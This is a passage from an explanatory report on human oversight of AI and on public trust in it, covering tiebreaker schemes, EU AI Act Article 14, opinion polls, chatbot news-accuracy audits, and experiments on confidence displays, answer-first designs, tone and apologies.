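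The same accuracy could be more useful in training, where developers can collect many judgements of each answer. If 11 people are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right 92% of the time. If each person is right only 58% of the time, about 100 people are needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

Prior beliefs can undermine this calculation, because people who share a misconception don't make independent mistakes. On a question where a popular myth leaves each person with only a 30% chance of being right, the majority of 11 people will be right just 8% of the time, and adding more people makes it worse. A set of questions that people answer with 70% accuracy on average can still include some like this. To find out whether debate makes human judgement reliable enough, researchers would need to measure how well it works on the questions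 most people get wrong, as well as on average. For some technical questions, developers can avoid the problem by asking for something a computer can check, such as a formal proof.

### Keeping human and AI judgements apart

Debate is meant to help people make better use of an AI's arguments. Berger and colleagues instead propose that people judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. In their method, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI assess the case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If not, a second person, who also judges independently, breaks the tie.

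They compared this method with ordinary AI advice on the ten datasets described earlier. They took judgements people had made without AI help and worked out what would have happened with every possible pairing of first and second person. The method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

The method worked better because an independent tiebreaker settled disagreements. When the AI was correct, the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people given AI advice switched to its correct answer. A tiebreaker has no first answer to defend and no AI recommendation to distrust, so prior beliefs about the AI don't affect the decision.

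But tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, much less often than people with AI advice did. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker method was about 12 points less accurate than AI advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The method might be a poor choice for a job where a rare AI error could be disastrous.

The method also requires paying a second person, who was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Hospitals could keep the cost down by having junior doctors judge first and senior doctors settle only the disagreements. That would also improve the results, since accuracy rose most when a weak first judge had a strong tiebreaker.

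With h for the accuracy of each person and a for the accuracy of the AI, and with independent mistakes, the accuracy of the method is:

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the tiebreaker are right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the method is right 83% of the time.

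This advantage disappears if the AI is much better than the people. It follows from the formula that the method beats the AI alone only if:

(h / (1 − h))² > a / (1 − a)

People who are right 70% of the time can improve on an AI that is right up to about 84% of the time, but for people who are right 58% of the time, that limit falls to about 66%. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so human tiebreakers mostly rejected correct answers. The method is therefore better suited to doctors than to people who know little about the subject.

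Using a second person as a tiebreaker also doesn't change anyone's prior beliefs about the subject. Two former workers from the factory would outvote a chatbot that gave the correct death toll. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody consults the second person. Because Berger and colleagues recombined existing judgements, their results can't show how tiebreakers would behave if they knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed.

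### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use the system or follow its output, and stop the system. The Act separately requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

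Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name and says that overseers must be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may not achieve much. In the flight simulator experiments, students who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law focuses on the companies that supply AI and so doesn't deal adequately with the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

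For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police and border authorities. A second check adds little if it relies on the same resemblance, as happened with the lineups in the wrongful arrests.

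These duties don't apply yet. The EU planned to apply many of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but it postponed them in an amending law that, according to the law firm Cooley, took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. According to DLA Piper, another law firm, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to many systems used in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

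### Can people do what the law asks?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies from around the world and found that they were based on the assumption that people could oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require.

Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the supplier blame the person who was supposed to catch the errors. He proposes that agencies first be required to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their planned oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

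Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions for effective oversight: overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own conduct, and suitable intentions. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that institutions shouldn't simply trust overseers. He recommends safeguards such as collective decisions, limited terms of office, and a duty to give reasons.

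The experiments support parts of both positions. People who checked emissions data caught most of the errors they could find by looking at a table, but missed most of those that required knowledge of the reporting rules. Oversight can work when people have evidence that doesn't come from the AI and know how to use it. A law can require an organisation to provide that evidence, but non-experts may still not know how to interpret it.

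The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used an AI that discriminated, while others used one that the researchers had designed to be fair.

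The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions were less biased by gender with the fair AI, but still reflected their own prejudices. The discriminatory AI's bias affected their decisions even though they didn't favour its advice, which differs from the selective adherence that researchers looked for among Dutch school boards. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

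The overseers' task was also hard to do one case at a time. A bank may have good reasons to refuse a loan to a foreign applicant, so a single refusal rarely reveals discrimination. An auditor who compares refusal rates for similar applicants across thousands of decisions is much more likely to find it, and doesn't need an opinion about any single decision.

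## Can public trust be brought into line with how reliable AI is?

Most people who use a chatbot will never see an audit of it. They decide whether to believe its answers partly from a general impression of how trustworthy AI is. Campaigns to build trust in AI, or to make people more sceptical of it, try to change that impression, which may not help much if the AI is reliable on some questions and not others.

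### Why average trust is the wrong target

Suppose a user asks a chatbot equally often about dates, which it gets right 90% of the time, and casualty figures, which it gets right 50% of the time. If she has 70% confidence in every answer, her trust matches the chatbot's average accuracy, but it is 20 points too low for dates and 20 points too high for casualty figures.

She also owns an encyclopedia that she knows is right 65% of the time on both subjects, and she uses whichever source she trusts more.

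| Her trust in the chatbot | Source for dates | Source for casualty figures | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on everything | Chatbot (90% right) | Chatbot (50% right) | 70% |
| 60% on everything | Encyclopedia (65%) | Encyclopedia (65%) | 65% |
| 90% on dates, 50% on casualty figures | Chatbot (90%) | Encyclopedia (65%) | 77.5% |

If she trusts the chatbot equally on everything, she can't do better than 70%. Raising her trust would change nothing, and lowering it to 60% would make her less accurate.

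*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. The researchers asked 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and half of these answers were deliberately wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other source.

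When the chatbot was right, people whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly. When it was wrong, they had about 0.7 times the odds. The two effects cancelled out, so trust made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. The researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have influenced it.

Knowledge of chatbots looked more useful. People who rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and were not clearly less accurate when it was right. But their advantage across all questions was not quite statistically significant.

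### What the polls measure

Many Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), also from September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

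Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked in 2021, the ratio was only about two to one.

None of those questions asked whether AI gives correct answers. A person might fear AI because they think it is extremely capable. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about both concern and trust in the information AI generates:

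| Group | Very concerned about AI | Trust its information most or almost all of the time | Trust it hardly ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 28% | 19% | 29% |
| Democrats | 49% | 20% | 28% |
| Say they know a great deal about AI | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Say they know hardly anything about AI | 31% | 12% | 44% |

Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to be very concerned, but the two groups trusted AI's information equally. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were more concerned and more trusting than those who said they knew hardly anything, though these last two groups had only about 200 and 270 people.

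Overall, 21% trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, and 76% trusted it only some of the time or hardly ever. These shares had barely changed since April 2025, although the share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The poll can't show whether the public trusts AI too little, because "only some of the time", the most common answer, would be a reasonable level of trust in the chatbot that is good at dates and bad at casualty figures.

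People can also find a source useful without trusting it fully. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February. Of all adults, 28% said that chatbots made them better informed, which is more than half of users, and 5% said that chatbots made them less informed.

Health surveys also show mixed trust in AI. Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) reports that nearly everyone who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. But in an earlier Pew survey, only 18% of users rated chatbots' health information as very or extremely accurate, according to Healthcare Dive. Among people who used AI tools often, 45% did. Frequent use may build trust, or people who trust chatbots may use them more. A Gallup poll described in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026)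 found recent users split almost evenly between trusting, distrusting and doing neither.

In its March poll, Quinnipiac also asked people to suppose that an AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81% still wanted both an AI and a human involved, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only the AI. One of the university's computer scientists took this as a sign of distrust. Wanting both could also be good judgement, because a human and an AI together can outperform the AI alone even when the AI is somewhat better than the human, as they did in several of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed.

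### Errors in the news and who gets the blame

Polls like these would be more informative alongside a measure of how often AI is right about the same subject. For news, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC provided one in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. In a smaller BBC test published earlier that year, 51% of answers had significant problems.

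These figures don't measure AI's reliability in general. News changes quickly, which makes outdated answers more likely, and broadcasters have their own interest in how AI companies use their work.

The BBC also surveyed audiences in the UK. Just over a third of adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to produce accurate news summaries. When people saw errors in a summary, they blamed the news organisation as well as the AI's developer, even if the AI had introduced the error.

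People's beliefs about how reliable chatbots are may affect how they divide blame between a chatbot and its source. Suppose a reader finds a mistake in a chatbot's summary of a BBC article and believes that 2% of BBC articles contain such mistakes. If she thinks chatbots distort 18% of accurate articles, she should be about 90% sure that the chatbot is at fault. If she thinks they distort only 1%, she should be about 33% sure, and she will mostly blame the BBC. A chatbot's mistake can therefore make a reader who trusts chatbots too much lose trust mainly in the accurate source it was summarising.

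### Beliefs that go out of date

An accurate belief about AI can be wrong a year later. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of very hard questions from many academic subjects, and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools. Someone who tried a chatbot on expert questions in early 2025 and gave up on it may have judged it correctly but may now underestimate newer models.

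Yazan and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing their experiment. They had planned to use questions that chatbots had answered badly on Search Arena, a public site where people compare AI answers. But newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

Chatbots often keep the same name when the model behind them changes, so people can easily judge a new model by an old one's mistakes. Suppose someone saw an old version answer 4 out of 10 questions correctly, and the new version is right 90% of the time. If he counts all the answers as one record, he will need to see about 90 new ones before his estimate reaches 85%, and he won't see any of them if he stopped using the chatbot after the first 10.

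Benchmark scores, which summarise performance on a fixed set of questions, can't replace this kind of experience. *Humanity's Last Exam* screened out questions that the models of the time could answer, so the early scores were low partly by design. Neither the early 8% score nor the later 74.2% measures how often chatbots get everyday questions wrong or misreport news stories.

Favourable beliefs can go out of date too. When Yazan and colleagues ran their experiment, Suriname had the most forest per person, but by the end of November Guyana did. A chatbot that had learned the right answer would then have been wrong, even though the chatbot itself had not changed.

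### Saying how sure the machine is

If reliability varies from question to question, a chatbot could help by saying how sure it is of each answer. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which they published in a journal in 2025. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these give a measure of its internal confidence. The researchers compared that measure with people's confidence in the same answers in two ways:

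- The calibration gap is the difference between the model's confidence and people's confidence in its answers.
- The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people's confidence does.

It matters both that a user's average confidence matches a chatbot's average accuracy and that she is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A user who is 70% confident in every answer from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time meets only the first condition.

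In one study, participants read a model's answers to exam-style questions, along with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With the model's usual explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express doubt where the model's internal confidence was low, participants became less overconfident and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

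Li and Aral (2025) got a less encouraging result in a large experiment on AI search. Highlighting how confident the AI was in its statements made people less willing to trust the information, whether that confidence was high or low, so it did not direct trust to the better answers. Perhaps any visible sign of confidence reminds people that an AI can be wrong, while a phrase such as "I'm not sure" is easier to apply to one particular answer.

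The method also depends on the model's internal confidence being a good guide to whether its answer is correct. If a model assigns high confidence to a popular myth, wording that matches that confidence will mislead people more.

### Answering first or slowing down

Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. When the AI was wrong, these groups relied on it less than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately.

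People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which gives companies a reason not to use them. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

People who become less over-reliant on AI may be rejecting more of its correct answers too, so a drop in over-reliance doesn't show that they have become better at spotting errors. This seems to have happened in *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues (2022). Those who had to record their own reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. People may feel they have to defend an answer once they have committed to it.

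Whether such a design helps depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose that answering first raises people's accuracy from 40% to 55% when the AI is wrong, but lowers it from 90% to 85% when the AI is right. The gain is three times the loss, so the design helps only if the AI is right less than 75% of the time. A hospital that adopted it for an inaccurate system might need to drop it after switching to a more accurate one.

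### Links, checks and a cooler tone

Many chatbots now link to their sources, which should let people check important answers, but people may treat the links themselves as evidence. *Just Checking* (2025), a blog post on trust in AI, describes another of Li and Aral's findings, that citations and links made people trust AI-generated content more even when the citations were wrong or invented.

Few people may open the sources that a chatbot cites. The chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment gave sources for its answers, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Looking elsewhere was mostly a matter of habit, as 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether people checked its answer, and people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check.

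Opening more web pages didn't make people more accurate either, though consulting other AI tools did. This may be partly because the researchers had picked wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm the chatbot's mistake.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested a tool built for checking information with 477 people. Each person asked a supposed health assistant one question and got false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was more conversational for some participants than for others. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it, some could choose whether to click, and the rest had none of these.

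McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trusted a more conversational assistant more, and that a warning icon alone didn't change this. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check. Nearly half did so when checking was optional, but they may already have been more doubtful.

The experiment gave everyone false information, so a tool that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful. A tool that checks claims should also support the true ones, but the experiment couldn't show whether people would respond properly both when the tool supported a claim and when it contradicted one.

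There is better evidence on tone. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a warm chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". These participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with its wrong answers and about 1.9 times the odds of agreeing with its right ones, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. A cooler tone would therefore probably reduce agreement with right and wrong answers by about the same amount. That would help people who trust their chatbot too much but harm those who already trust it too little.

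### Apologies and explanations

Other remedies apply after an error. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* describes a study in which 37 people saw AI agents make mistakes and then either apologise sincerely and accept the blame or shift it to others. Participants thought the agents that accepted blame were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), an experiment with 162 people, compared a routine apology from a chatbot with an empathic one and one that explained what had gone wrong. People generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured the empathic apology when the chatbot had shown bias and had no clear preference when it had made something up.

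Both experiments measured how people felt about the chatbot, not whether they became better at judging its next answer. An apology doesn't make a chatbot more accurate, so people who think it more intelligent because it apologised may judge it less accurately than before.

An explanation of an error could be more useful if it helped people predict where the next one will occur. A chatbot that gave the wrong death toll for a factory fire might explain that it often confuses figures from similar events. The user would then have a reason to check its casualty figures and keep trusting its dates. But the explanation would have to be true, and a chatbot's account of its own errors is often a guess, so a developer who has tested the system is a better source.

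### Persuading people to accept algorithms

Some researchers study the opposite problem, where people reject algorithms that would help them. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, which is small by the usual convention. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The approaches the researchers considered promising included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

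These results show whether people accept algorithms, but not how well they separate good advice from bad. Greater acceptance is enough when an algorithm is better than its users across the whole task, as Dietvorst and colleagues' statistical model seems to have been. For a chatbot whose accuracy varies, the same techniques could increase reliance on its worst answers. Telling people that a million others find a chatbot useful doesn't help them judge whether it has given the correct number of workers killed in a fire.

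Paying people for accuracy and giving them feedback seems to improve their judgement of when to rely on an AI. Presenting the AI as a "black box" may also help. Publishing accuracy figures may not be enough, since they made little difference in the experiment by Kovach and colleagues.

### People who already have a strong opinion

Few of these remedies were aimed at people like the former worker, who already had a strong belief about the subject. The tests used exam questions, meal ingredients and obscure facts, on which few participants could have had settled views. The veterinary radiologists had expert knowledge, but they formed their opinions of each X-ray during the study. Research on algorithm aversion deals with beliefs about the machine, and shows little about what happens when a person is attached to a particular answer.

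Liao and Sundar tested the role of prior beliefs only indirectly, using claims that many people presumably doubt, such as that ginger works better than chemotherapy. A conversational tone still made such claims more credible. Debate has been tested more directly, with COVID-19 sceptics among the judges, and it worked less well on people who were confident in a wrong answer.

Even an accurate statement of uncertainty will affect people differently if they start from different beliefs. The former worker is 90% sure that more than twelve people died. Suppose a chatbot tells him the toll was twelve. If the answer comes with a stated confidence of 90%, and he accepts that figure as the chance that the answer is right, his belief falls to 50% under Bayes' rule. If the stated confidence is 60%, his belief falls only to 86%.

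The journalist, who thinks there is only a 10% chance that more than twelve people died, is better off if a chatbot that wrongly says more did expresses less confidence. If it claims to be 90% sure, the journalist's belief in the higher toll rises to 50%, but if it claims to be 60% sure, it rises only to 14%. However, the former worker's false belief hardly changes when the chatbot expresses that lower confidence.
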